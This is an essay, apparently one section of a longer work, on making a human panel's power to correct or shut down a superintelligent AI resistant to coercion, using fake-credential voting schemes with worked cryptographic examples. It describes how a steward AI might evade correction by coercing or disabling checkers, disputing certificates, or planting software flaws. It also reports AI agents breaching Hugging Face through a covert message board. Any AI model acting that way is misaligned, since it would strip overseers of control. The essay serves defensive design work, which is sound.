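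A coercer can easily cover a window that short. Clarkson and colleagues assume that he cannot control a voter throughout an entire election, because she could never register or vote if he did. When the window lasts an hour, he needs to hold Ines for only an hour. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* uses a definition of coercion resistance that requires a threatened voter to almost always achieve her own goal as well as deceive the coercer. If Ines wants to approve an emergency restriction but never gets a moment alone, she can still deceive him with a useless credential, but she fails to achieve her goal because the panel never receives her approval.

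Even if a corrector gets away from her coercer, the timing of her next entry can expose her. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), a paper on voting systems in which people can delegate their votes, describes a coercer who makes a voter submit his chosen ballot just before the deadline, then checks that nothing follows it. The paper recommends anonymous credentials like JCJ's against this attack. It also warns that a coercer may notice a new submission soon after his visit, a leak its analysis leaves out. Such an entry could stand out among ten ballots, though it might pass unnoticed among thousands. Correctors could set their devices to send entries at random times within the window, but an emergency would leave little time to spread them over.

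A two-stage procedure might ease this conflict. A few correctors could order an immediate pause, which would expire unless the full panel confirmed it within a longer window. The pause would have weak protection against coercion, so it should do as little damage as possible if someone forced the correctors to order it.

A steward may run for decades, much longer than an election, so its correctors might reuse their credentials. *TRIP* (2022) describes a voting design in which people register in person once and use the same credentials in successive elections. Clarkson and colleagues also allow reuse, but note that the election authorities must then stay honest across all the elections involved. For a steward, this could mean trusting the same institutions for most of a corrector's career. Each window also gives the coercer another chance to compare what he ordered with what happened.

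Opening windows on a regular schedule would avoid revealing when somebody wants a change. Every corrector could submit an entry each day, usually "no change", so that an entry on the day of a threat would look routine. This would give seven people a daily chore and delay any command that arrives between windows.

A timetable would also reduce the power of whoever opens and closes the poll. Clarkson and colleagues consider a corrupt supervisor who stops an election early, and advise the voters and talliers to stop participating. That makes sense for an election because the authorities can hold it again. But if correctors stopped participating in a corrupted decision window, the steward would carry on uncorrected, which may be what the coercer wants. Neither JCJ nor Civitas is designed to guarantee that the system stays available under attack. For correction, that guarantee matters as much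 as secrecy, and it would have to come from outside these designs.

The public may also expect correctors, unlike ordinary voters, to answer for their decisions. Ditz and colleagues consider it a security threat if bribed or coerced oversight staff can alter the logs and hide forbidden actions. Fake credentials are designed to let a corrector deny what she did. They protect Ines from the man who threatened her, but they also hide what a colleague did if he approved a disastrous command for money. A panel could publish reasons for each command without saying who approved it, but that would not replace personal responsibility.

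### Who can stop an AI today?

Today, a single official, company or small on-call team often holds the power to stop an AI system. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity during a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

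OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that when an AI monitor alerts staff to apparently dangerous behaviour, they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. CyberScoop reports that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically. An automatic pause also helps against coercion, because forcing the staff to stay silent no longer keeps the system running. A coercer would have to make somebody declare a false alarm. A similar rule could pause a steward after a serious alarm unless four correctors voted to let it continue. The checkers would void any coerced votes to continue, but someone who could trigger the alarm could then halt the steward without threatening anybody.

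Commercial products also give the decision to operators. Axios describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or an entire company account. It blocks the credentials that the agents need to work.

There is little law on who should hold this power. *The Law of Stop* surveys forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and finds binding requirements about stopping in only seven. It concludes that no American instrument written for AI confers the power to halt a running system. The order to Anthropic in June was an export-control measure. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

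The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut a system down after a serious incident. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their approval, and an appeal to the secretary would not suspend the order. Someone trying to force a shutdown would therefore need to coerce only the secretary, though the courts could review the order afterwards. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Klaassen and Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown and when one is justified.

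Other proposals make control over an AI depend on cryptographic keys or permissions. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Whoever issued the licences could stop an AI by withholding them, but the issuer could then be coerced instead.

The forum post *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* instead proposes dividing control among several custodians. The AI would compute only on encrypted data, and any *m* of *n* custodians could combine their pieces of the key to pass readable information in or out. If the AI misbehaved, they would destroy enough pieces to make that impossible. With seven custodians and a threshold of four, that means destroying four pieces. A commenter objects that the AI might coerce enough of the custodians, and a reply points out that it would first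 have to discover who they were. But the proposal would give a custodian who had been identified and threatened no way to pretend to obey.

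## How does a corrector get a credential that a coercer cannot verify?

Ines could deceive the man outside her home because she knew which number was real and he didn't. She had received the real credential earlier, when he wasn't there. If he had watched it arrive, he could have copied it. If he had registered in her name, he would have received the real credential instead of her. A fake credential therefore depends on an earlier moment when the coercer can neither watch the corrector nor impersonate her.

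JCJ assumes that such a moment exists and leaves the details open. The final version of *TRIP*, presented at a computer systems conference in October 2025, argues that fake credentials move the hardest problem from voting to registration rather than solve it. Part of the difficulty is that the corrector needs to check her credential, since a dishonest registrar could give her a fake and keep the real one. But if she could show the result to anyone else, a coercer could demand to see it.

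### A credential made of several shares

Civitas divides the registrar's work so that voters don't have to trust a single body. Its registrar only decides who is entitled to vote, and several bodies called registration tellers create the credentials. Each teller picks a random value as its share of a voter's credential, encrypts it with the checkers' public key and publishes the encrypted share. The credential is the product of all the shares, so the tellers can leak or forge it only if they all collude.

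El Gamal encryption suits this scheme because multiplying encrypted values gives an encryption of their product, so anyone can compute a voter's entry on the roll from the published shares without learning her credential. The table shows how three tellers might create a credential for Ines, using the same small numbers as before (remainders after division by 23, and a public key of 8).

| | Share | Random number | Encrypted share |
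|---|---|---|---|
| First teller | 2 | 1 | (2, 16) |
| Second teller | 3 | 2 | (4, 8) |
| Third teller | 18 | 3 | (8, 16) |
| Product | 16 | | (18, 1) |

Ines contacts each teller, proves who she is with a registration key, and receives a share. She multiplies the three shares to get her credential, 16. The pair (18, 1) on the roll also decrypts to 16.

### A proof that convinces only one person

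Ines also has to know that each share she receives is the one its teller published. If the second teller sent her 6 instead of 3, her credential would be worthless, and the system would never alert her.

The teller could convince her by revealing its random number, 2. She would encrypt 3 with it, get (4, 8) and see that this matches the published pair. But the man could then demand the random number and do the same calculation.

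Civitas avoids this with a second encryption. The teller encrypts the share again with a new random number, say 5, which gives (9, 2), and sends Ines the share, the new random number and the new pair. She can then check that (9, 2) contains 3. To show her that (9, 2) and the published (4, 8) contain the same value, the teller uses a designated-verifier proof, which convinces only one chosen person.

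For this purpose, Ines has another key pair, called her designation key. The proof shows that either the two pairs contain the same value or whoever made the proof knows her private designation key. Ines knows the teller doesn't have that key, so she concludes that the pairs match. The man can't conclude this, because Ines could have made the proof herself.

That is also how she deceives him. She replaces the second teller's share with a random value, say 8, so the three shares now multiply to 12. She encrypts the 8 with the random number 5, which gives (9, 13), and uses her private designation key to forge a proof that this pair matches (4, 8). The man can multiply the shares and check all three proofs, and everything will look right. Her entry on the roll hasn't changed, so any approval he submits with 12 will fail.

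She has to choose carefully which share to replace. If the man controls the first teller, he already knows that its share was 2, so he could tell the credential was fake if she replaced that share.

### What Civitas takes for granted

Clarkson and colleagues list the conditions under which this scheme protects a voter. The first is that the coercer cannot impersonate her during registration. They chose registration for this requirement because it involves an identity check and can happen long before the election.

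However, a voter who registers online identifies herself with a private key, and a coercer can demand that too. One defence is to make the key too valuable to give away. Estonia's identity card, for example, can also produce legally binding signatures, so few people would sell it, but a threat might still make them hand it over. Clarkson and colleagues recommend registering in person with at least one teller where impersonation is a real danger.

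The voter must also trust at least one teller and share an untappable channel with it, a connection that the coercer cannot listen to at all. Ordinary encryption isn't enough, because the man could record all the encrypted messages between Ines and the tellers and later make her device decrypt them. He would then have every genuine share, and she couldn't lie about any of them. The Civitas software erases the shares once it has combined them, but this helps only if the man hasn't tampered with the software. Ines also has to know which teller is honest so that she can replace the right share.

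Finally, the voter must trust the device she votes with, because a corrupted one could send her credential and vote to the coercer. Voters may choose their own device and software, perhaps from a political party or another organisation they trust. Clarkson and colleagues admit that the rest of the machine might still be compromised, and that some voters might have to travel to use a trustworthy one.

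A dishonest teller can also refuse to issue a valid share. Ines would notice, but she couldn't prove it to anyone else, because the proofs are designed to convince only her. Clarkson and colleagues suggest that she register again together with an outside auditor, who could confirm the teller's misconduct.

### Coercion that starts before registration

Clarkson and colleagues claimed that Civitas resists coercion under these conditions. Küsters and Truderung (2009) tried to prove the claim in *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols*, but found two attacks that each need only one dishonest teller working with the coercer.

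In the simpler attack, the coercer forbids the voter to register. The dishonest teller tells the coercer who has registered, so the voter can't disobey in secret, and she can't vote without all her shares.

The other attack is harder to notice. The coercer demands the voter's private key before she registers and gives it to the dishonest teller. With that key, the teller can forge a designated-verifier proof just as the voter can, so it sends her a worthless share with a proof that looks valid. She may collect a share from every teller and still hold a credential that doesn't count.

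Küsters and Truderung found that Civitas does resist coercion if all the tellers are honest, but that assumption largely defeats the purpose of having several. It also resists coercion if the voter only wants to stop the coercer from casting a valid vote and doesn't insist on casting her own. In the case they consider most interesting, coercion starts only after registration, and the voter can still vote as she wishes even if some tellers are dishonest. Their definition requires only that the coercer can't be certain she disobeyed. It ignores probabilities, so he may still be able to make a good guess.

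Correctors often need only the weaker goal of stopping the coercer when he wants to loosen control of the steward. But if the steward has gone wrong and needs restricting, a worthless credential is as damaging as forced silence. If four of the seven correctors had worthless credentials, the panel could not issue any valid command, and it might find out only in an emergency.

The panel could look for this problem by holding a rehearsal before anyone leaves the registration building. Each corrector would submit one test approval and check that it had arrived, and the checkers would confirm that there were exactly seven entries, all valid. They would then have to destroy the record, because a coercer who obtained a list of entries known to be valid could order Ines to show how she had produced hers and so test the credential she gave him.

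### The order of printing

TRIP takes a different approach to registration. It is part of Votegral, an online voting system that also covers casting and counting votes. In *Votegral*, a doctoral thesis on the system, Merino (2025) observes that there have been few practical versions of fake credentials and little evidence that people can use them.

The 2022 version of *TRIP* explains why Civitas would be awkward to run in person. A voter would have to visit several officials, ideally in separate offices so that they would find it harder to collude. She would also need a device to check their proofs, but a coercer could order her to record the visit on it. Letting her make her own credential beforehand wouldn't help, because the coercer could make it for her and send her in with it.

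In TRIP, the voter shows her identity documents to one official, who gives her a ticket to a privacy booth. Inside are a kiosk with a printer, a pen and a stack of envelopes, each printed with a different random code. To make her real credential, she goes through these steps:

1. She scans her ticket.
2. The kiosk prints a symbol and a first code on a strip of paper.
3. She picks any envelope with the same symbol and scans its code.
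4. The kiosk prints two more codes. She puts the strip in the envelope and marks it so that she will recognise it.

To make a fake credential, she scans an envelope *first*, and the kiosk then prints the whole strip at once. She can make as many fakes as she likes, within reason, and marks them differently. Afterwards, only her memory and her own marks show which credential is real.

The order matters because the codes form a zero-knowledge proof. In the earlier example, the announcement was 9, the challenge 2 and the answer 11. Someone who knows beforehand that the challenge will be 2 can work backwards without the key. They could pick 4 as the answer and calculate 2⁴, which leaves 16. Dividing that by 8², which leaves 18, gives 6. If they announce 6 and answer 4, the proof passes the check, because 2⁴ and 6 × 8² both leave 16. Someone who sees only the written numbers therefore cannot tell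 this forged proof from the genuine one.

In TRIP, the first code contains the announcement, the envelope supplies the challenge, and the answer comes last. When the voter makes her real credential, the kiosk must fix the announcement before she chooses an envelope, so it can cheat only by guessing the challenge correctly. When she makes a fake, the kiosk has the challenge from the start and can construct a proof to fit it. She has seen which process took place, but a coercer sees only the finished strips. The symbol is meant to make her wait for the first code before she chooses an envelope.

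In TRIP, every credential from the same visit has its own key pair but carries the same tag, an encryption of the real credential's public key. Every strip also carries a proof that the tag encrypts that credential's public key, though this is true only for the real credential. When the voter leaves, the official scans the tag on any one of her credentials, and it becomes her entry on the roll. The count then works much as in JCJ, with the checkers matching keys to tags.

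The envelope hides the part of the strip that contains the secret key until the voter scans her real credential into a device she trusts. If the coercer controls her own device, she can use a friend's.

### How long registration takes, and who must trust the kiosk

*TRIP* reports how long the equipment took to issue one real and one fake credential on four kinds of computer. The total wait was 19.7 seconds on a shop-counter kiosk and 15.8 seconds on a MacBook Pro, mostly for printing and scanning codes. A script ran the tests, so these figures exclude the time people need to read instructions and choose envelopes. The equipment itself would cause little delay.

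The cryptography alone took 45 milliseconds per voter in a simulated election with a million voters, compared with 771 for Civitas. The difference would hardly matter for a panel of seven.

More importantly, threatened voters have to trust the kiosk more than other voters do, because it knows which credential is real and could tell the coercer. Voters who aren't under threat can check the kiosk's work by watching the order in which it prints. TRIP accepts this on the grounds that coercion is hopefully rare. It might not be rare among correctors, since each of the seven is an obvious target.

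A small panel is also worse at catching a kiosk that steals credentials. In the related user study, *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), 10 per cent of participants reported a dishonest kiosk without warning, and 47 per cent after security training. At the lower rate, a kiosk that cheated 50 voters would go unnoticed less than 1 per cent of the time. But a thief who wants to command the steward needs only four real credentials. If correctors noticed the fraud independently at these rates, he would go unnoticed about 66 per cent of the time without training and 8 per cent with it. The rehearsal described above would also help, because a corrector whose credential had been stolen would submit an invalid entry.

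### Issuing credentials to seven people

A small panel of correctors could take precautions that would be impractical for a whole electorate. The strongest objection to in-person registration under Civitas is that millions of people would each have to deal with several officials. Seven correctors could reasonably spend a day visiting several tellers run by institutions that don't answer to one another. Each teller could use a TRIP-style kiosk to prove that its share of the credential was genuine, and no single machine would know the whole credential. This combination would need its own security proof.

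Correctors should register as early as possible, preferably before their names become public, because a coercer who doesn't yet know whom to threaten can't demand their keys or forbid them to register. Registration should also be a condition of taking office. If someone stopped Ines from registering, the other correctors would see an empty seat and could appoint a replacement. TRIP's designers similarly suggest that a country that votes only online might make registration a duty, like jury service.

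The room where correctors make their credentials needs protection against hidden devices. With a camera, a corrector could record which credential she made first, either because a coercer forced her to or because she hoped to sell it. With a computer, she could follow a coercer's order to choose her envelope by a calculation on the first printed code, which the TRIP team thinks an ordinary voter couldn't do in her head. The coercer could later check whether the code and the envelope match, as they would for a real credential but probably not for a fake. The team considers metal detectors too costly for most registration offices but more practical at embassies and military bases, which often have them already. A corrector panel would justify the expense of metal detectors too.

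A coercer outside the room who learns exactly how many credentials Ines made can demand all of them and use every one, knowing that one must be real. The noise of the printer or the length of her visit might reveal the number. TRIP's designers suggest quieter printers, random delays and a random minimum number of fakes for each voter. TRIP also publishes the total number of envelopes used, which is a risk for a small panel. The total reveals little about any one voter among thousands, but if Ines registered alone, it would reveal her exact number. Correctors should therefore register together, and the registrar should keep the total secret.

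The steward must not be able to observe registration either. If it had gone wrong and knew which credentials were real, it could tell a coercer or even approve commands itself. It might also be able to observe much more than any human could, especially if it ran the building's power supply, the phone network or the factory that made the kiosk. The equipment should therefore stay off every network, and people independent of the steward should build and inspect it. The TRIP team ran its software on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and says that registration could work on battery power. Such a setup would not depend on the grid and would leave less hardware to inspect.

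The device that a corrector uses afterwards is harder to protect. An ordinary phone runs too much software for anyone to rule out tampering by a superintelligent AI. A simple device that only submits commands would be safer, but a coercer could confiscate it and let Ines use it only in front of him. The TRIP paper makes the same objection to voting systems that issue each person one smart card. Correctors could instead have access to several such devices in different places, including some outside their homes.

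Some correctors might be unable to hide a real credential, for example because someone searches them as soon as they leave. TRIP has an optional feature that lets a voter in that position assign her vote to a political party in the booth and leave with only fake credentials. A corrector could similarly assign her approval to a colleague. That might protect Ines, but the colleague would then hold two approvals and be a more attractive target.

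### Replacing a credential that may be exposed

Even a careful corrector may hand over her real credential in panic, or realise that somebody has searched her desk. She then needs a new one. In TRIP, a new registration cancels all of the voter's earlier credentials, so any credential the coercer took stops working and becomes, in effect, a fake.

Lost credentials are harder to replace in Civitas. Its tellers may erase their shares of a credential after delivering them, which keeps a coercer from obtaining the shares later but also means the tellers can't reissue the credential if it is lost. They would have to cancel it and create a new one, and Clarkson and colleagues leave that procedure for future work.

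The coercer may well notice a replacement. TRIP notifies voters by post or electronically of every registration in their name, so that they can catch an impostor. Registrations also appear on a public log. If the coercer has forbidden Ines to register again, he can see that she has disobeyed. Keeping registrations secret would protect her from him, but it would also let a corrupt official register in her name without her finding out.

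The TRIP paper suggests a way around this. Besides setting an expiry date, the authorities could require some voters, chosen at random, to renew early. They could then add anyone who had secretly asked for help to that group, and a coercer couldn't tell that person's renewal from the others. With only seven correctors, it would be simpler to renew all the credentials at once, at irregular intervals and whenever any corrector privately requests it. Ines could truthfully tell the man that everyone had to renew, and give him a new fake when she came back.

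The renewals would have to happen often, even when nobody has asked for one, or each one would suggest that someone was in trouble. They would also have to be quick, because if decision windows open every day, a stolen credential may count that same night, and a renewal a week later would be too late.

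## Who checks whether a credential is real?

Ines's fake credential protects her only if somebody can tell it from her real one. If that checker is dishonest, it could void a genuine approval, so that a shutdown fails. It could also accept a fake, so that the man's order to suspend the watch over the power grid goes through. Or it could tell the man that Ines had lied to him.

In the voting papers, talliers check whether a credential is real. They may favour a candidate, but they are not candidates themselves. A steward that checked credentials would be judging commands about itself. The table compares this with three other arrangements.

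| Who checks | Void a genuine approval or accept a fake? | Tell the coercer? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steward | Yes | Yes | Probably nobody |
| One human office or sealed device | Yes | Yes | Probably nobody |
| Several checkers with shares of the key | Yes, and one dishonest checker may be enough | Only if enough of them collude | Possibly nobody |
| Several checkers who also publish a proof | Only with an invalid proof | Only if enough of them collude | Anyone who checks the proof would notice a false count, but nobody would notice a leak |

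### If the steward checks

Giving the steward the private key has some appeal. It never sleeps, and it could probably guard the key better than any human office.

Suppose four correctors approve a shutdown with their real credentials, but the steward keeps running and claims that only three of the approvals were valid. With ordinary signing keys, anyone could disprove this by counting the four signatures. If the system allows fake credentials, observers can't tell whether the steward correctly rejected a fake approval or ignored a real order.

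The four correctors could say publicly that they meant the command. The steward could reply that one of them must have mistyped her credential, or that a coercer was telling her what to say. Ines couldn't settle the matter by publishing her credential, because outsiders can't tell whether it is real either.

Some invented figures show how much evidence this destroys. Suppose people think there is a 1 per cent chance that the steward would disobey a shutdown order, and that 10 per cent of shutdowns that four correctors sincerely want would fail anyway because of mistakes or threats. If a shutdown then fails, the chance that the steward is disobedient rises only to about 9 per cent. Few governments would cut the power to a system that runs their hospitals because of so weak a suspicion. If people knew that all four signatures were valid and the steward was still running, they would have much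 less doubt that it had disobeyed.

The steward could address the suspicion by publishing a proof that it counted correctly. It could then no longer void genuine approvals unnoticed, but it could still read every credential and tell a coercer which ones were fake. The only way to keep the credentials secret from the steward is to give the key to someone else.

### A result that others certify

The natural answer is to have the steward execute only a result that others have certified. Independent checkers would process the credentials and publish a certificate with the command, the decision window, the result and the proofs. The steward would hold no part of the key. It would verify the certificate and carry out the command.

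This removes most of the steward's excuse for disobeying. It can't claim that an approval was fake, because it never learns which ones were. If it keeps running after the checkers publish a valid shutdown certificate, anyone can see that it has disobeyed. The certificate can't make it obey, but people would know they had to stop it some other way.

A steward looking for a way out could still dispute the certificate. The designers should publish a short verification program in advance and make its result final. The checkers should also send each certificate to the people who run the backup systems, so that the steward can't pretend it never arrived.

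The weakness is that the checkers can now block a correction by issuing no certificate, which lets the steward carry on without breaking any rule. A steward trying to avoid correction would therefore have a reason to bribe, threaten or disable them, as would a human coercer who wanted to keep the steward running. So it matters how many checkers an attacker would have to compromise.

### One office or one sealed device

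If a single human office checks credentials, an attacker needs to coerce only one person. Fake credentials would then protect seven people by making an eighth, the official who holds the key, the obvious target. The man outside Ines's home could threaten that official instead and learn at once whether her number was real. He could also make the official void the approvals of correctors he had never met.

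Threats to family can coerce a person who checks credentials, but not a sealed device. The device could hold the key in tamper-resistant hardware and output only whether a command had reached the quorum. But the correctors would have to trust whoever designed, built and delivered it. If it had a hidden instruction to void every shutdown command, it would work normally until the first one, and then its output would look like an ordinary failed vote.

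Bernhard and colleagues discuss software independence, which a voting system has if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. A sealed device that outputs only yes or no lacks this property, however well it is engineered. It is also a single point of failure, because if it breaks and there is no copy of the key, nobody can validate a command.

### Several checkers, each with a share of the key

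Splitting the key among several checkers makes leaks harder. If any *t* of *n* checkers can use the key together, then *t* dishonest ones can read every credential, and *n* − *t* + 1 can block every result by refusing to take part.

Juels and colleagues require a majority of the checkers to test a credential, so with five checkers, any three could expose Ines or block a command. Civitas requires all the checkers, which it calls tabulation tellers, so all five would have to collude to expose her, but any one could stop the count.

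Under that rule, one bribed checker could stop a steward from being shut down. The correctors could expel the checker, but they would then need a new key, and someone would have to encrypt the roll again. A majority rule seems better, even though it makes a leak easier. The five checkers should answer to institutions that have little reason to help one another, preferably in different countries.

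Splitting the key is not enough to ensure an honest count. The equivalence test that compares an approval with the roll ends in a joint decryption, where a result of 1 means the credentials match. Suppose two checkers hold the shares 1 and 2 of the private key 3, as in the earlier examples, and must decrypt the pair (3, 4). The first checker contributes 3¹ = 3 and the second 3² = 9. The product of these contributions is 4 modulo 23. Dividing the second number in the pair by this product gives 4 / 4 = 1, so the approval counts.

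If the second checker contributes 6 instead of 9, the product is 18 and 4 / 18 leaves 13, so the approval looks invalid. The 13 doesn't look suspicious, because the test is designed to turn every mismatch into an unpredictable number.

The same checker can also make a fake credential count as real. Suppose the pair is (3, 16), which correctly decrypts to 4, a mismatch. If the checker waits for the other's contribution of 3 and then contributes 13, the product is 16, and 16 / 16 = 1, which shows a match. The shuffle hides which approval came from the coercer, but the dishonest checker could do this to every approval that failed.

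### A proof that anyone can check

To prevent this, each checker must prove that it used its real share. When the checkers create the key, each one publishes the base, 2, raised to the power of its share. The second checker's public value is therefore 2² = 4. Later, that checker has to show that raising 2 to its secret share gives 4 and that raising 3 to the same share gives its contribution, 9.

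The proof resembles the earlier proof of knowing a key, but with two calculations side by side:

1. The checker picks a random number, say 5, and announces 2⁵ and 3⁵, which leave 9 and 13.
2. It receives a challenge, say 2, and answers 5 + 2 × 2 = 9.
3. A verifier checks that 2⁹ and 9 × 4² leave the same remainder, which is 6, and that 3⁹ and 13 × 9² do too, which is 18.

If the checker had contributed 6, the last step would have compared 18 with the remainder of 13 × 6², which is 8, and the proof would have failed. With numbers of realistic size, a checker has practically no chance of passing with a false contribution.

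Clarkson and colleagues use proofs of this kind in Civitas and require others for the rest of the count, including the shuffles. They conclude that one honest tabulation teller is enough to preserve coercion resistance, and that the proofs reveal a false count even if all the tellers collude. These differ because a false count leaves evidence in the public record. If all five checkers privately tell the man that Ines deceived him, they leave no record to inspect.

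One honest teller protects a small panel slightly less than it protects an electorate. Civitas verifies the shuffles by making each teller reveal part of its shuffle, which shows a little about where the entries went. Clarkson and colleagues note that when all but one of the tellers are corrupt, this can halve the group in which an entry is hidden, from ten to five in a record of ten entries. They estimate that extra shuffles would fix the problem and add at most 3 per cent to the counting time, which a panel of seven could easily accept.

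Someone also has to check the proofs. Bernhard and colleagues stress that a verifiable result is verified only if enough people do the checks, report failures and get the authorities to act. The correctors, several governments and a few universities could run a steward's verification program after every window.

They would also need to know what to do when a proof fails. If they ignored the result and tried again with the same checkers, a dishonest one could delay a shutdown indefinitely. It would be better to name reserve checkers in advance, give them shares of the key and let them take over within minutes. But adding reserves without raising the number of shares required makes collusion easier, so the panel would have to account for the reserves when choosing that number.

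### Real credentials in the wrong hands

A correct count still gives the wrong result if somebody else has used the correctors' real credentials. Rønne points out in *JCJ with Improved Verifiability Guarantees* that enough colluding talliers can decrypt the credentials and cast valid votes in anyone's name. The registration tellers could do the same if all of them pooled their shares. The published proofs would still be valid, because the credentials are real.

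Smyth, Frink and Clarkson (2021), in *Election Verifiability*, likewise find that JCJ's trust assumption keeps it from ensuring that only eligible voters vote. They also find cases where JCJ fails to count recorded ballots, and they propose a variant that satisfies a weaker definition of verifiability.

Collusion among checkers may be the most dangerous attack in this section for a steward. If three of five checkers colluded under a majority rule, they could decrypt the whole roll and submit four approvals to lift every restriction. The steward would receive a valid certificate and obey. If later entries replaced earlier ones, the conspirators could wait until the window had almost closed and override the correctors' choices. Ines might notice that someone else had used her credential, but she couldn't prove it, because she could have sent both entries herself.

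Rønne's remedy adds a secret that only the voter knows. In the last section, Ines received the shares 2, 3 and 18, which are 2 raised to the powers 1, 8 and 6, modulo 23. In Rønne's version, the tellers send her the powers themselves. They add up to 15, which is equivalent to 4 because the powers of 2 repeat after eleven steps. Ines also has a secret number, say 5, and has published 2⁵, which is 9. Her credential is 2⁴⁺⁵ = 2⁹, which is 6.

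The tellers can work out the 6 by multiplying 2⁴ by her published 9, and the checkers can decrypt it from the roll. But a valid approval must now include a zero-knowledge proof that the sender knows which power of 2 gives 6. That power is also 9, and only Ines knows it. In this small example anyone could find it by trying all eleven powers, but that would be impractical with realistically large numbers. She can still deceive the man by giving him another power picked at random.

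The remedy takes only a few extra calculations per approval, so a panel should adopt it. Rønne says it doesn't improve coercion resistance, though. The colluding checkers could no longer vote in Ines's name, but they could still tell the man that her credential was fake.

### Why nobody can tell Ines that her approval counted

After approving a shutdown, Ines would like a message confirming that her credential was valid, but the man could use the same message to test the number she gave him.

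She can work out part of the answer herself. She checked her credential at registration, she can find her encrypted entry in the public record, and the proofs show that the checkers counted every entry they should have. If her entry is missing, she can submit it again. But she can't rule out that she mistyped the credential.

Her device could help her catch typing mistakes by showing a small picture computed from whatever number she enters. She would recognise the picture for her real credential. A fake would produce a picture too, so the man couldn't tell from seeing one whether the credential was real.

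The invented replies that Juels and colleagues left for future work would not help, because Ines could not tell a true reply from a false one. A useful reply has to depend on something she knows and the man does not.

Iovino, Rial and colleagues (2017), in *Using Selene to Verify your Vote in JCJ*, sketch one way to do this. They combine JCJ with Selene, a voting system that publishes each vote next to a tracking number. Voters learn their own numbers only after the result is out. Applied to correctors, the procedure would go roughly like this:

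1. The checkers publish each valid choice beside a tracking number.
2. Ines uses the anonymous channel to send in her real credential, the fake she gave the man, and information that will lead him to a tracking number of her choice. She picks a number that stands beside the command he wanted.
3. Retrieval opens. When the man asks with the fake credential, the system leads him to that number.
4. When Ines asks with her real credential, she gets her own number and can see that her choice counted.

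An outsider couldn't plant a false answer for Ines, because a request works only if it contains her real credential. The replies also need a standard delay, or the man might recognise a false answer by how long it took.

This mechanism suits a large electorate better than a panel of seven. If no other corrector chose the man's command, Ines has no tracking number to show him. If three others did and one of them is his accomplice, she has a one-in-three chance of picking the accomplice's number, which would expose her. The list also reveals the exact count, which a panel could otherwise keep secret. Ines needs time alone after the count as well as before it. Iovino and colleagues leave the mechanism's security proofs to later work.

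Cortier and Lallemand prove that, under the same trust assumptions, a voting system can't keep votes private unless voters can check that their ballots count. In an extreme case, if someone could secretly remove the other six correctors' entries, the published result would be Ines's choice. For the panel, the sensible compromise is to let correctors verify their entries and the count, but to send no confirmation that a credential was real.

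### Should the steward discount coerced orders itself?

So far the steward has obeyed any valid certificate, but it might know that something is wrong. For example, it could see from a street camera that four correctors were approving a command at gunpoint and that, in their panic, they had all used their real credentials.

Supporters of conditional obedience argue that the steward should refuse. The correctors don't want the command carried out, so obeying serves only the coercer. Anyone who seizes the correction channel can use a steward that always obeys. People expect a good employee to refuse an order that a robber is forcing the manager to give, and it would be odd to expect less of a superintelligent AI.

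The opposing argument is that correction exists for cases where the steward's judgement has gone wrong. A steward with distorted goals might sincerely conclude that anyone who wanted to shut it down must be under pressure. It could also find some pressure in almost any decision, since correctors have employers, governments and frightened families. If the steward may decide which orders are legitimate, it has the final say over its own correction, and a steward good enough to be trusted with that would hardly need correctors.

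The second argument seems stronger for shutdowns and new restrictions. Wrongly refusing one could leave a dangerous steward in control with no later chance to stop it. For commands that loosen control, the steward could have a little discretion. If it saw signs of coercion, it could delay the command once, for a fixed period, and ask the correctors to vote again. It should give no public reason, since announcing that Ines was under threat might get her hurt.

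Fake credentials avoid much of this dispute because they leave the judgement to the corrector. Ines knows whether she is acting freely better than anyone could tell from a camera, and she decides which credential to use. The steward would need to use its own judgement only when threatened correctors had given away their real credentials.

### Checkers with the same software

Five independent institutions offer little protection if they all run the same program. Clarkson and colleagues warn that an insider at the software supplier could corrupt every teller at once by hiding malicious code in the program. They think this could break coercion resistance but not verifiability, and they recommend that the authorities use different implementations.

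A superintelligent steward would make the problem much worse, because it might have helped write the operating systems, cryptographic libraries or chip design tools. A single hidden flaw could then send it every share of the key. Even honest checkers' encryption would be at risk if their computers produced predictable random numbers, because its secrecy depends on those numbers.

The verifiers need different software too, because the published proofs can expose a corrupt count only if somebody checks them with a program that the attacker hasn't corrupted. A program that verifies a proof can be much simpler than the system that produced it. For a count of ten entries, several teams could each write a verifier from the published rules and run it on old or very simple computers without a network connection. They should do this without the steward's help.

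Mathematical proofs that the software is correct would also help, and a computer can check them line by line. But *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about AI discoveries in cryptography, cautions that these proofs depend heavily on how people formulate the theorem, and that human experts often have to check the formulation. For instance, a proof that a program never prints its share of the key might not rule out that the program's running time reveals the share. An attacker more capable than the experts would look for such omissions.

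### If the mathematics fails

All these arrangements also depend on the encryption, for which Clarkson and colleagues list three assumptions. RSA, a widely used public-key system, must be secure. SHA-256, the formula that produces the challenges in the proofs, must behave like a source of random numbers. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption must also hold, and they consider it the most fundamental because JCJ's security proof depends on it.

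RSA would be the easiest to replace, because Civitas uses it mainly to sign official messages and the designers chose it for convenience. The Diffie–Hellman assumption protects the fake credentials. If it failed, the man could test the number Ines gave him against her entry on the roll without any checker's help.

A quantum computer large enough to break El Gamal would also defeat Rønne's remedy by revealing the secret powers. If SHA-256 remained secure, the decryption proof described above might still expose a false contribution, because no secret power would fit that contribution. But an attacker who could submit four valid approvals would not need to falsify the count.

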